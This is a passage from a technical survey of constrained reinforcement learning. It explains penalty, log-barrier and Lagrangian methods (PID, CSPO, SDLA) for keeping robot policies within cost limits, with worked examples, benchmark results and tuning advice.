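Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to set κ. The first starts κ low and multiplies it by a constant factor at each gradient step, up to a cap, ending the update if the policy moves too far from the old one. The second rescales the advantages to a standard spread, after which a single fixed κ worked well across their tasks. In five training runs per method on two tasks, P3O did better on both return and constraint satisfaction than CPO and an adaptive-penalty version of PPO. In a navigation task with separate limits for hazards and pillars, P3O adds one penalty term for each cost,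 so the robot cannot make up for hitting pillars by avoiding hazards.

### Log barriers

P3O's penalty starts at the limit. A log barrier starts well before it. *IPO* (2019), short for interior-point policy optimisation, adds a term to PPO's objective that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit:

maximise J_R(π) + (1/t) · log(d − J_C(π))

The designer picks t. On the stretch between C and B, one more unit of cost adds 0.35 to the return and lowers the barrier term by 1/(t · (d − J_C)). These effects balance when d − J_C = 1/(0.35t). With t = 1, the robot's cost is 7.14, which is 2.86 below the limit, and its return is 12.5. With t = 20, the cost is 9.86 and the return is 13.45, and with t = 50 they are 9.94 and 13.48. Each return is 1/t below that of the best feasible policy.

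At the stopping point, the slope of the barrier is 0.35 whatever the value of t, so the barrier applies the right weight without anyone supplying it. This and having a single peak, where the linear penalty had a tie, are its main advantages over a fixed β.

The drawback is that the barrier steepens suddenly when t is large. With t = 50, its slope is 0.02 at a cost of 9, 0.2 at 9.9 and 2 at 9.99. A cost estimated from a batch of episodes is rarely accurate to a tenth of a unit, so the penalty may be negligible in one update and overwhelming in the next.

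The barrier also requires a feasible starting policy. If the robot begins on route A, the formula includes the logarithm of −50, which is undefined. Zhang and colleagues raise this as one of their main objections to IPO, because a new policy is often over the limit and IPO then needs a separate recovery phase.

In theory a log barrier rules out any violation, but in practice IPO often ends up over the limit. Belouadah and colleagues ran it on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, and its final cost exceeded the limit on eight of them, by 0.6 to 9.7. On the hopping robot it also had the lowest return of the twelve methods they tested, 186 against 607 for the next lowest. The violations probably occur because noisy estimates and imperfect steps carry the policy past the limit, where the program has to replace the infinite penalty with a finite one.

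*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a barrier to control how quickly the policy approaches the cost limit. For updates that raise the cost, the barrier condition is equivalent to letting each update use up at most a fixed fraction w of the remaining margin. An exact penalty can enforce this rule. With w = 0.4 and a limit of 10, a robot that starts on route C could move to a cost of 4, then 6.4, then 7.84, approaching the limit without aiming past it.

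### Two recent designs

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that penalties such as P3O's make training unstable because they switch on abruptly at the limit. They make the same complaint about IPO, wrongly, since a log barrier acts before the limit. Their own method, IP3O, replaces P3O's max(0, x), where x is the predicted excess over the limit, with a smooth curve:

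penalty = η · x if x ≥ 0, and η · α · (exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Above the limit, this penalty is the same as P3O's. Below the limit it is negative, so it acts as a bonus for staying safe. The bonus levels off at ηα, because a bonus that kept growing would reward the robot for staying far from danger and never reaching its goal. The number α sets how far below the limit the bonus still matters. With α = 0.5, the curve's slope one unit below the limit is 14 per cent of its slope at the limit.

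The bonus moves the stopping point, so α is better thought of as a built-in safety margin. With the η of 20 that Hazra and colleagues use, the robot with four routes would stop at a cost of 9.6 if α = 0.1, at 8.0 if α = 0.5 and at 6.0 if α = 1. They state a theorem that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained problem once η is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier. The four-route example contradicts this, since the peak lies below the limit for any η above 0.35. They concede in their supplement that the penalty keeps lowering the cost after the policy has met the limit, and that this restricts the return.

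The experiments fit that reading. In the Velocity tasks, with a limit of 25 and α = 0.5, IP3O's curves stayed within the limit and reached better returns than the other methods that complied. Lowering α to 0.1 on two of the robots in these tasks raised the reward but led to frequent violations, while raising α above 0.5 added little safety. In the Goal and Button tasks, with α = 0.1, the policy often broke the limit. In a third set of tasks, with α = 1.0, IP3O had the best compliance but a slightly lower reward. The experiments used a different α for each set of tasks, so the designer still has to tune it.

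Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, repair the log barrier instead. (They abbreviate their method to PCPO, as does the older projection-based method.) Write x for the predicted excess again, so that x is negative for a feasible policy. The penalty is

−(1/τ) · log(−x) if x ≤ −1/τ², and τx − (1/τ) · log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise

The first part is IPO's barrier, with τ in place of t. Very close to the limit, where the barrier's slope reaches τ, the penalty continues as a straight line with that slope, so the two parts meet without a jump or a kink. With τ = 1, the line begins at a cost of 9, so the robot still stops at 7.14. Starting on route A now incurs a penalty of 51, where IPO had no value, so training can start there and recover. But because the slope never exceeds τ, the designer must make τ larger than the right weight.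 With τ = 0.3, the penalty for the four routes is linear, and the robot takes route B at a cost of 20.

Yang and colleagues prove that their problem's optimum is within m/τ of the constrained one, where m is the number of constraints, plus an allowance for a bonus they add for exploring near the limit. The bonus grows with the size of an action's cost advantage and fades out as the policy moves away from the limit. They intend it to encourage safe behaviour, but the formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that sharply raises the cost gets as large a bonus as one that sharply lowers it, and only the barrier distinguishes between them.

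The method was tested on four walking and running robots, with six training runs each. Each robot's cost limit was half the cost incurred by a policy trained without constraints.

| Robot | Cost limit | IPO return | IPO cost | Proactive return | Proactive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,096 | 247 | 1,342 | 239 |
| Walker | 333 | 3,138 | 344 | 3,572 | 313 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,966 | 505 | 3,752 | 449 |
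| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,835 | 476 | 3,747 | 432 |

The new method kept its average cost 3 to 6 per cent under the limit on every robot. IPO exceeded the limit on three of the four, including both robots on which it earned higher returns than the new method. Of the other five methods that Yang and colleagues ran, only EPO, which gets its penalty from a separate network, met all four limits, and the new method's returns were 20 to 40 per cent higher than EPO's. These are good results, though limits this loose are a mild test. The hopper's limit of 250 is ten times what most benchmark studies allow.

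### Calculating a penalty that is large enough

All these methods need a number that exceeds some unknown threshold. *ROSARL* tries to calculate one from the environment itself, for tasks where entering an unsafe state ends the episode. Its Minmax penalty replaces the reward for entering such a state with

min( R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C )

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest average time to end the episode across all policies and starting states. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions fully determine the outcome and approaches 0 when the outcome is mostly luck.

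The simplest test case has a goal two steps from the start, with a reward of −1 for each step, and an unsafe state one step away. If the unsafe state carries a penalty of less than 2, the best policy is to go straight to it, because that loses less reward than taking two steps to the goal. With D = 2 and C = 1, the formula gives the same threshold, a penalty of (−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2. If random slips reduced C to 0.5 and left D unchanged, the formula would give −4.

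*ROSARL* includes a theorem that any penalty heavier than this makes the optimal policy as safe as the environment allows, whatever the task. The theorem also includes the converse, that any lighter penalty gives an unsafe policy. This seems too strong, because in the same test case a lighter penalty calculated without D was enough when slips were frequent. Taken literally, the definition of C also makes it zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, such as two safe routes to the same goal, and the formula then breaks down.

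The practical algorithm avoids this by never computing D or C. It tracks the highest and lowest values the critic has predicted so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty. In a small grid with a lava square, where a quarter of the moves were random, fixed penalties that were too small led to policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the researchers made moves more random. In a version of the Goal task where touching a hazard ends the episode, TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often than either CPO or TRPO with an adaptive penalty, but its return was somewhat lower.

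The method aims for the lowest possible probability of failure, so it doesn't need a limit. Of the four routes, it would always choose C. It also treats every unsafe state as equally bad, so breaking a vase gets the same penalty as hitting a child. This may be acceptable for harms that should never happen. But when a designer is willing to accept a moderate cost, the method gives up return to make the policy safer than the designer requires.

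### Over-caution from heavy penalties

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of raising the penalty to make a policy safer. They trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, with a low and a high penalty on two tracking tasks. In one, a simulated vehicle follows a winding path that strays outside its lane. In the other, a quadrotor flies a vertical loop whose top is above a 3-metre ceiling. They trained ten policies per method and tested each over 1,000 episodes. For comparison, the table includes their own method, which is given the equations of motion and corrects any unsafe action before it is carried out.

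| Task | Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping | Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 8.12 m |
| Lane-keeping | High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | none |
| Lane-keeping | Action correction | 100% | 0.53 m | none |
| Quadrotor | Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Quadrotor | High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |
| Quadrotor | Action correction | 100% | 0.59 m | none |

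The high penalty worked as a safety measure, but in lane-keeping it doubled the error. Safety did not require this, since the last method shows that a policy could stay in its lane in every episode and still track the path to within 0.53 metres. The low-penalty policies tracked it no more closely, even though they were freer to leave the lane. Yun and colleagues tried only two weights, so an intermediate one might have done better than either. But a weight that is merely too high should only move a policy along the frontier, and the high-penalty policies were well below it.

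A policy can end up below the frontier because the penalty applies from the first episode, when the policy is still incompetent. Suppose an untrained robot fails nine times out of ten when it heads for the goal. Reaching the goal earns 1, failing incurs a penalty P, and staying near the start earns nothing. Heading for the goal therefore earns 0.1 − 0.9P on average. With P = 0.1, this is slightly positive, and the robot keeps practising. With P = 1, it is −0.8, and the robot learns to stay put. A skilled policy that fails only one time in twenty would earn 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 with P = 1, but the robot never gets enough practice to become skilled.

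Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, reproduced this in a small grid world. An agent has to cross an island to a goal. Stepping into the water ends the episode with a penalty, and only the goal gives a reward. They trained a standard deep Q-network on images of the grid, using four island layouts so that the agent could not memorise one sequence of moves.

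The agent learned to step back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps. Its network predicted similarly low values for every square on the island, including those far from the water. Training on early failures had lowered the predictions for safe squares as well as dangerous ones, and because the agent then stopped exploring, it collected no evidence to correct them.

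The problem with such a run shows in the return curve, which levels off early at a low value. A graph of violations alone makes the run look successful, because failures drop quickly and stay low. Episode length helps confirm the problem, since a frozen agent uses the full time limit in nearly every episode. A count of visits to each state, or a histogram of the critic's predictions, can distinguish an agent that has stopped exploring from one that is still exploring but has not found the goal.

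When Mani and colleagues added each square's distance from the nearest water to the agent's input, the same algorithm with the same penalty learned to reach the goal. Its predicted values were low next to the water and high further away. The agent could therefore learn under this penalty, as long as the network could distinguish the squares it applied to.

A real robot seldom has a map of distances to danger, so they train a second network to predict from the current state how many steps remain until the agent reaches an unsafe state. The network outputs a probability for each range of steps up to a fixed horizon. For training, they label each state in the agent's own episodes with the number of steps that passed before the next violation, or with the full horizon if there was none. The policy then receives the prediction as part of its input. The reward, the cost and the algorithm stay the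 same.

They added the predictor to several existing methods. With CPO, the success rate in a driving simulator rose from 9 to 47 per cent, and the total cost over training fell from 2,715 to 1,997. On the easier Goal task, the return rose from 6.3 to 11.6 and the cost per 100 steps of training fell from 1.61 to 1.49. The improvement was largest with camera images as input, where the return rose from 2.5 to 8.1. Five training runs are few for results this variable (the 47 per cent has a spread of 34 points), but return rose and cost fell for all four methods in their main comparison.

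When Mani and colleagues gave the policy only a single number for the risk under the current policy, it did no better than plain CPO, probably because CPO's cost critic already contains the same information. Training the predictor only on recent episodes helped, but less than training it on a longer history that included older policies. This fits the island example, where the agent's recent experience was confined to a few squares.

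The predictor still cannot detect dangers beyond its horizon. A robot at the start of a long one-way track that ends in a hazard is already in danger, but the network rates its state as safe because the hazard is many steps away.

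## Penalties that adjust during training

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess the slope of the return-cost frontier at the limit. Lagrangian methods search for it during training. They raise the penalty weight when the policy's cost is over the limit and lower it when the cost is under. The weight is then the multiplier λ in the Lagrangian, L = J_R − λ · (J_C − d). Training changes the policy to increase L and changes λ to decrease it. Adding one unit to λ lowers L by J_C − d, so the step that decreases L is

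λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d))

The learning rate η sets how fast λ moves. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would turn the penalty into a reward for danger. With several costs, each has its own multiplier. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes some methods that learn a multiplier for every state.

### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

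PPO-Lagrangian adds this update to ordinary PPO. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Average the total cost per episode to estimate J_C.
3. Update λ with the formula above.
4. Use a reward critic and a cost critic to estimate A_R and A_C for each action in the batch.
5. Combine them into one advantage, (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).
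6. Make several passes of PPO's clipped update with the combined advantage, and train both critics on the same batch.

Some versions update λ at the end of the round, so the policy update uses the previous value.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the advantages at a steady size. For an action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1, the combined advantage is 1 at λ = 0.5 and −0.7 at λ = 9. Without the division, the second value would be −7. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses this scaling because a large λ can otherwise change the network so much in one update that learning becomes unstable.

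Belouadah and colleagues use typical settings, starting λ at 0.001 and setting η to 0.035. They collect 20,000 steps per round, or about 20 full-length episodes, so each estimate of J_C is noisy. A run of 10 million steps updates λ 500 times.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, also learns λ but has only one critic. It uses r − λc as the reward, and its critic predicts the future total. Suppose a state has a future return of 17 and a future cost of 20. At λ = 0.3, the critic should predict 17 − 0.3 × 20 = 11. If λ rises to 0.4, the correct prediction becomes 9, and the critic needs more training to learn it. Separate critics predict 17 and 20 at either value of λ, so PPO-Lagrangian can combine their predictions with the new λ immediately. Stooke and colleagues chose separate critics for this reason. RCPO's convergence proof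 assumes that λ changes more slowly than the policy. When λ changes slowly, a single critic has time to adjust, but training can pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### The four routes with a moving multiplier

We return to the robot with four routes, with a limit of 10, η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0. We assume the robot finds the best single route for each λ before the next update.

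| Update | λ | Best route | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | 60 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | C | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | C | 0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | B | 20 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | C | 0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | B | 20 | +0.1 |

The robot then alternates between C and B forever. Over each pair of updates, its average return is 13.5 and its average cost is 10, which matches the best feasible policy. But no single policy in the sequence has a cost of 10, and the last one has a cost of 0 or 20, depending on when training stops.

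The average comes out right because of the update rule. Each update adds at least η(J_C − d) to λ, so over N updates

average cost ≤ d + (λ_N − λ_0) / (ηN)

As long as λ stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero. In the example, the average cost is 10 + 0.4/0.06 = 16.7 after six updates and 10.04 after 1,000. To benefit from this guarantee, the designer would have to save every network and pick one at random for each episode. In practice people deploy the last network, and a guarantee about the average does not limit that network's cost.

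A different learning rate does not solve the problem. With η = 0.001, λ climbs so slowly that the first 27 policies exceed the limit, and the robot still ends up alternating between B and C. With η = 0.1, the first update takes λ to 5. The robot then takes route C for five updates while λ falls back to 0. After that, the robot returns to A and the cycle repeats. The average cost is again 10, but the average return is only 11.7, and training may end on the policy with a cost of 60.

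Cost cannot go below zero, so λ can fall by at most ηd per update, but there is no similar limit on how much it can rise. In the Velocity task, the unconstrained ant has a cost of 944. With a limit of 25, a policy with that cost adds 919η to λ in one update. Undoing that takes at least 37 updates, even if the ant never exceeds the speed limit in any of them, so one bad batch can make the policy too cautious for a long time.

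### Why the multiplier lags

A real network changes a little at each update instead of jumping from one best route to another, and it can choose between routes at random. Suppose the robot takes B with some probability and C otherwise. One more unit of expected cost then adds 0.35 to the return and λ to the penalty, so training raises the cost when λ is below 0.35 and lowers it when λ is above. Suppose also that each policy update changes the cost by 20 × (0.35 − λ), and that λ starts at the right value, 0.35, but the cost starts at 16. Each round updates λ first and then the policy.

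| Update | λ, ordinary rule | Cost, ordinary rule | λ, with proportional term | Cost, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 16.0 | 0.35 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 10.0 | 0.43 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 4.0 | 0.32 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 10.1 | 0.34 | 10.3 |
| 13 | 0.29 | 16.0 | 0.35 | 10.3 |

Under the ordinary rule, λ rises whenever the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling. It therefore peaks just as the cost falls back to 10, and the excess penalty pushes the cost down to 4. By the time λ has come down, the cost is rising back to 16. The cycle repeats about every 14 updates and never dies out.

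Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern in training, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They point out that the ordinary rule is what engineers call integral control, since λ is η times the running sum of past violations. They treat training as an oscillating system, like a weight on a spring, whose damping comes from the curvature of return and cost. The example has no damping because the stretch between B and C is straight.

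### PID control of the multiplier

The last two columns of the table add 0.02 times the current excess cost to λ. The cost now dips to 7.7 and stays within half a unit of the limit from the eighth update on. This is the proportional term of a PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative), a standard device in thermostats and industrial machinery. Stooke and colleagues compute λ at each update as

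λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

- Δ = J_C − d is the present violation. The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost goes over the limit and takes the extra penalty away as soon as the cost comes back.
- I is the running sum of Δ, with a floor of zero. The integral term is the ordinary Lagrangian update, with K_I in place of η. It is still necessary because Δ is zero at the limit, where the policy needs a steady penalty to stay put.
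- ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C) is the latest rise in cost. The derivative term can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit. It ignores falls in cost, so it never slows a recovery.

Cost estimates are noisy, and the difference between two of them is noisier. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages and compare the present cost with the cost 15 updates earlier.

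They tested the controller with PPO on Safety Gym, averaging four runs for each setting in their main comparisons. In a Button task with a four-legged robot, the ordinary rule with K_I = 0.01 made the cost oscillate, and adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillation at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Raising K_I also removed the oscillation, but at K_I = 0.1, λ swung between its extremes from one update to the next and the final return was lower. With the proportional term, the robot kept a high return over a much wider range of K_I. The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would help someone monitoring a robot that learns in the real world.

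PID control has three numbers to tune, and settings that suit one task can fail badly on another. Belouadah and colleagues ran a PID version of PPO on Safety Gymnasium. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, its return was 2,798, compared with 1,841 for PPO-Lagrangian, and both stayed within the cost limit of 25. On the Goal task with the simple point robot, its return was 6.4 at a cost of 25.1, compared with PPO-Lagrangian's return of 21.8 at a cost of 22.0.

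Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute this sensitivity to changes in the policy, which keep altering how the cost responds to λ. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than λ and adjusts λ to cancel that change. They also replace the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If a policy's cost is steady at 60, the limit is 10 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the target is 46.8 after 10 time units and 12.0 after 50. They report reductions of up to 74 per cent in the rate of violations and up to 89 per cent in their size. The moving target avoids a sudden jump in λ but by design allows violations early on, so it suits training in a simulator.

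### CSPO: scaling the correction by the gradient

PID control changes how λ responds to cost over time. Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), the method of Belouadah and colleagues, also takes account of how strongly the cost responds to a change in the network. Write g = J_C − d for the violation and ∇g for its gradient with respect to the network's parameters. If a small step changes g in proportion to ∇g, the shortest step that brings the policy back to the limit is

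Δθ = −(g / ‖∇g‖²) · ∇g, with length g / ‖∇g‖

Suppose the policy's cost is 5 over the limit. A step of length 0.5 is enough if the cost gradient has length 10, but the step must be 2.5 if the gradient has length 2. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty pushes the parameters by λ∇g, so it pushes five times as hard in the steep case, where a shorter step is enough. Belouadah and colleagues argue that this makes the policy overshoot where the cost is steep and recover slowly where it is flat.

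CSPO keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a squared penalty on the violation:

(α/2) · w · max(0, g)², where w = 1 / (‖∇g‖² + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that one correction aims to remove. The policy then trains as if its multiplier were

λ + α · w · max(0, g)

With α = 0.3 and a violation of 5, the extra weight is 0.3 × 5/100 = 0.015 in the steep case and 0.3 × 5/4 = 0.375 in the flat one. In both cases, a full step along the extra gradient lowers the predicted cost by 1.5, which is 30 per cent of the violation. Real training does not follow this arithmetic exactly, because the optimiser takes much smaller steps and the program clips and smooths w. Computing w requires only one extra gradient per round.

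The extra weight disappears as soon as the policy is within the limit, so it does not change the constrained problem's solution. A squared penalty alone would leave the policy slightly over the limit, as with the four routes, and the ordinary multiplier removes that excess. The guarantee for a single update is weaker. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step lowers the cost if the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/α. Below that threshold, the reward term may outweigh the correction.

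#### Results on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO in the same nine-task comparison as IPO, with a limit of 25. Four were Goal and Button tasks with the point robot and a small car, and five were Velocity tasks. They trained each of the twelve methods five times per task, for 10 million steps each time. The returns and costs below are averages of the middle half of the results from the last 100 of the 500 rounds.

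To study violations during training, the researchers defined three more measures:

- Violation frequency is the share of rounds with an average cost over the limit, leaving out the first 30 per cent of training.
- Time to safety is the number of rounds from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it.

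For violations, their detailed results give counts instead of frequencies. In the table, the CSPO figure comes first in the last two columns.

| Task | CSPO return (cost) | PPO-Lagrangian return (cost) | Time to safety | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 3.1 / 7.1 | 66 / 112 |
| PointButton | 10.15 (24.4) | 9.05 (24.1) | 3.7 / 5.1 | 104 / 83 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 4.2 / 7.2 | 117 / 141 |
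| CarButton | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 4.5 / 11.8 | 116 / 214 |
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 5.2 / 14.0 | 123 / 122 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 4.9 / 9.7 | 101 / 140 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 8.2 / 26.3 | 40 / 110 |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 2.3 / 20.7 | 13 / 83 |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 4.4 / 8.7 | 20 / 28 |

CSPO stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four. CSPO also recovered faster on every task. Its advantage in return is less certain. On PointGoal, the uncertainty ranges of the two methods overlap, and PPO-Lagrangian stayed further below the cost limit. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS, an older method that first finds an improved policy and then fits the network to it, returned 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, far above CSPO's return of 2,008. The PID version of PPO also did better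 than CSPO there. CSPO had a small advantage in tuning, because it used α = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for the Velocity tasks, while Belouadah and colleagues list a single penalty setting for each of the other penalty methods.

Quick recovery does not always mean less time over the limit. On Ant, CSPO spent as many rounds over the limit as PPO-Lagrangian, but in shorter and more frequent spells. The violation counts must refer to rounds, because 123 separate violations of about five rounds each would not fit into 500 rounds. Reward preservation barely differs between the two methods. On PointGoal it is 1.000 for CSPO and 1.002 for PPO-Lagrangian. On CarButton, returns are close to zero, so their ratio means little.

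The comparison with APPO is the best test of the gradient scaling, because APPO also adds a squared penalty to the multiplier but does not scale it by the gradient. CSPO had clearly higher returns than APPO on Ant (3,232 against 2,961) and slightly higher returns on PointGoal. But APPO recovered faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, taking 3.2 rounds on HalfCheetah against CSPO's 8.2. CSPO was slower because its design makes it cautious where the cost is steep. Its recoveries on HalfCheetah took 4.2 rounds in the flattest regions and 7.5 in the steepest.

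### Structural Dual Adaptation: a smooth response

The ordinary rule and CSPO both move λ gradually. Another option is to solve for λ afresh after each batch. If the policy is fixed and λ is limited to between 0 and a cap λ_max, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian is 0 when the cost is under the limit and λ_max when it is over. This on-off response makes matters worse. With a cap of 10, the robot with four routes would alternate between A and C, and its average cost would be 30.

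Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the formula so that its solution varies smoothly with the cost. Write R and C for the return and cost of a single episode. Their method, SDLA, picks the λ between 0 and λ_max that minimises

τ · log( average of exp((R − λC)/τ) ) + λ · (d − J_C) + λ² / (2β)

Setting the slope to zero gives

λ = β · (J_C + m(λ) − d)

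with λ kept between 0 and λ_max. Here m(λ) is a weighted average of the episodes' costs, in which an episode's weight is exp((R − λC)/τ). Episodes with a high return after the penalty therefore count most. With τ = 1, an episode that scores 5 points more than another gets 148 times the weight, so m can come down to the cost of one or two episodes. If the best-scoring episodes are also dangerous, λ goes up, which makes sense because training is about to make the policy more like them.

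If every episode has the same cost C, the formula becomes λ = β(2C − d). With Yu and colleagues' settings (β = 0.1 and a cap of 10) and a limit of d = 25, λ is 0 up to a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit. The penalty therefore starts once the cost passes half the limit, while the ordinary rule raises λ only after a violation.

In the PPO version, each round collects episodes, updates the policy with the current λ and then finds the next λ by ternary search. The search compares the formula's values at two points inside the range, discards the third of the range that cannot contain the minimum, and repeats this 15 times to leave an interval about 0.02 wide. This method has no learning rate for λ, and the search added only about 1.5 per cent to the training time on Ant.

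#### What the smooth response gives up

An early penalty can keep the policy further below the limit than necessary. Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the robot mixes routes B and C. It will keep mixing only if λ = 0.35. Both routes then have the same penalised return, so m equals J_C and the formula becomes 0.35 = β(2J_C − 10). With β = 0.1, the robot settles at a cost of 6.75 and a return of 12.4, compared with 13.5 for the best feasible policy. With β = 0.02, it would settle at a cost of 13.75, which is over the limit. Only β = 0.035 gives a cost of exactly 10.

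Yu and colleagues prove more generally that the method reaches the constrained optimum if β equals the optimal multiplier divided by the weighted cost at the optimum. Calculating that β requires knowing the optimal multiplier, which training was supposed to find. But a β that is too large does limited harm. In the example, no β above 0.035 takes the cost below 5.

They also prove convergence for the last policy, not just for averages. The proof covers small problems with a table of action probabilities in place of a network, and a bonus for randomness. A change in λ changes the policy, which changes λ again, and the proof requires the second change in λ to be smaller than the first. This condition fails if the robot retrains fully to the best route after each update. Route A gives λ = 10 and route C gives λ = 0, so the robot alternates between them as it did with the on-off response. The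 proof also guarantees convergence only for a tiny range of β. With a cap of 10, τ = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of up to 1 per step, β would have to be below e^−1000, so the case for β = 0.1 rests on experiments.

#### Results

On the Velocity tasks, with five runs per method, SDLA kept the policy within the limit of 25 for much more of the training. The PPO-Lagrangian figures in the last two columns come from a separate set of runs.

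| Robot and method | Final return | Final cost | Updates over the limit | Average change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 3,206 | 22.5 | 38.7% | 0.0075 |
| Ant, SDLA | 3,200 | 19.7 | 6.7% | 0.087 |
| Walker, PPO-Lagrangian | 2,982 | 13.5 | 41.7% | 0.012 |
| Walker, SDLA | 3,147 | 14.2 | 13.0% | 0.115 |

The final returns are close, so the benefit is mostly during training. The last column also shows that λ can respond smoothly and still change a lot. It moved about ten times as much per update with SDLA as with PPO-Lagrangian, yet the cost crossed the limit less often.

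Some of this could come from starting the penalty at half the limit. To check, Yu and colleagues trained a version with a fixed starting point of 12.5 and the same slope. It exceeded the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates on Ant and 74.1 per cent on the swimming robot, compared with 6.7 and 27.1 per cent for SDLA, so using the current average cost in the formula also matters.

The published algorithm uses discounted costs, but a limit of 25 is far too loose for those, so the experiments presumably used undiscounted totals. Anyone who reimplements the method should check which of the two it needs.

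On HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks at three levels of difficulty where the agent sees only camera images, SDLA was the only method to meet the limit in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. But one of the biggest gains is hard to attribute to the multiplier. On the easiest level of the Armament Burden task, SDLA returned 19.5, compared with 9.7 for PPO without any penalty. A safety penalty cannot raise the highest achievable return, so ordinary PPO must have trained badly there. The baseline results came from archived runs, which makes it harder to tell whether the penalty helped the agent explore or the training differed in some other way.

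### Settings to try and signs of trouble

For PPO-Lagrangian, a starting λ of 0.001 and an η of 0.035 are reasonable first values. When Belouadah and colleagues varied the starting λ for CSPO, values from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar final policies, while 0.1 made the policy over-cautious and kept its cost well below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to both the starting λ and η. For CSPO, they also tried setting α to the violation divided by the limit, which gives 0.4 at a cost of 35. This kept the policy about as safe as a tuned α did, but did not reliably improve the return.

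In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, a PID controller worked better with K_P between 0.25 and 1, and K_I above 0.0001 and below 0.1. They divided costs by 10, so these gains may need adjusting for other code. Some programs update λ with an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each step, so the same η can behave differently in two programs.

The right λ depends on the units of the reward, so a designer who rescales the rewards has to rescale η or the PID gains by the same factor. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by scaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient before combining the two. With that change, the learning curves on PointGoal were nearly identical for rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

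A plot of λ next to the cost and the return helps to diagnose most problems.

| What the plot shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost swings slowly around the limit, and λ peaks as the cost comes back down to it | λ lags behind the policy | Add a proportional term or a correction like CSPO's |
| λ jumps between very low and very high values, and the return is poor | η is too high or the cost estimate too noisy | Lower η or average over more episodes |
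| Cost stays far below the limit while λ remains high | λ started too high, or one bad batch pushed it up | Lower the starting value or cap λ |
| Cost stays over the limit while λ creeps up | η is too low | Raise η or the starting value |
| λ keeps rising but the cost has stopped falling | The limit may be unachievable, or the cost critic may be poor | Train on cost alone to find the lowest achievable cost |

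Even when the plot looks healthy, the last network may come from a bad point in a cycle. A sensible precaution is to save several networks from late in training, test each one over many episodes, and choose the one with the highest return among those within the limit. The chosen network needs a second test on new episodes, because picking the best of several noisy results favours a network that was lucky in the first test.

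## Safety-regularised optimisation: penalising actions by their long-term cost

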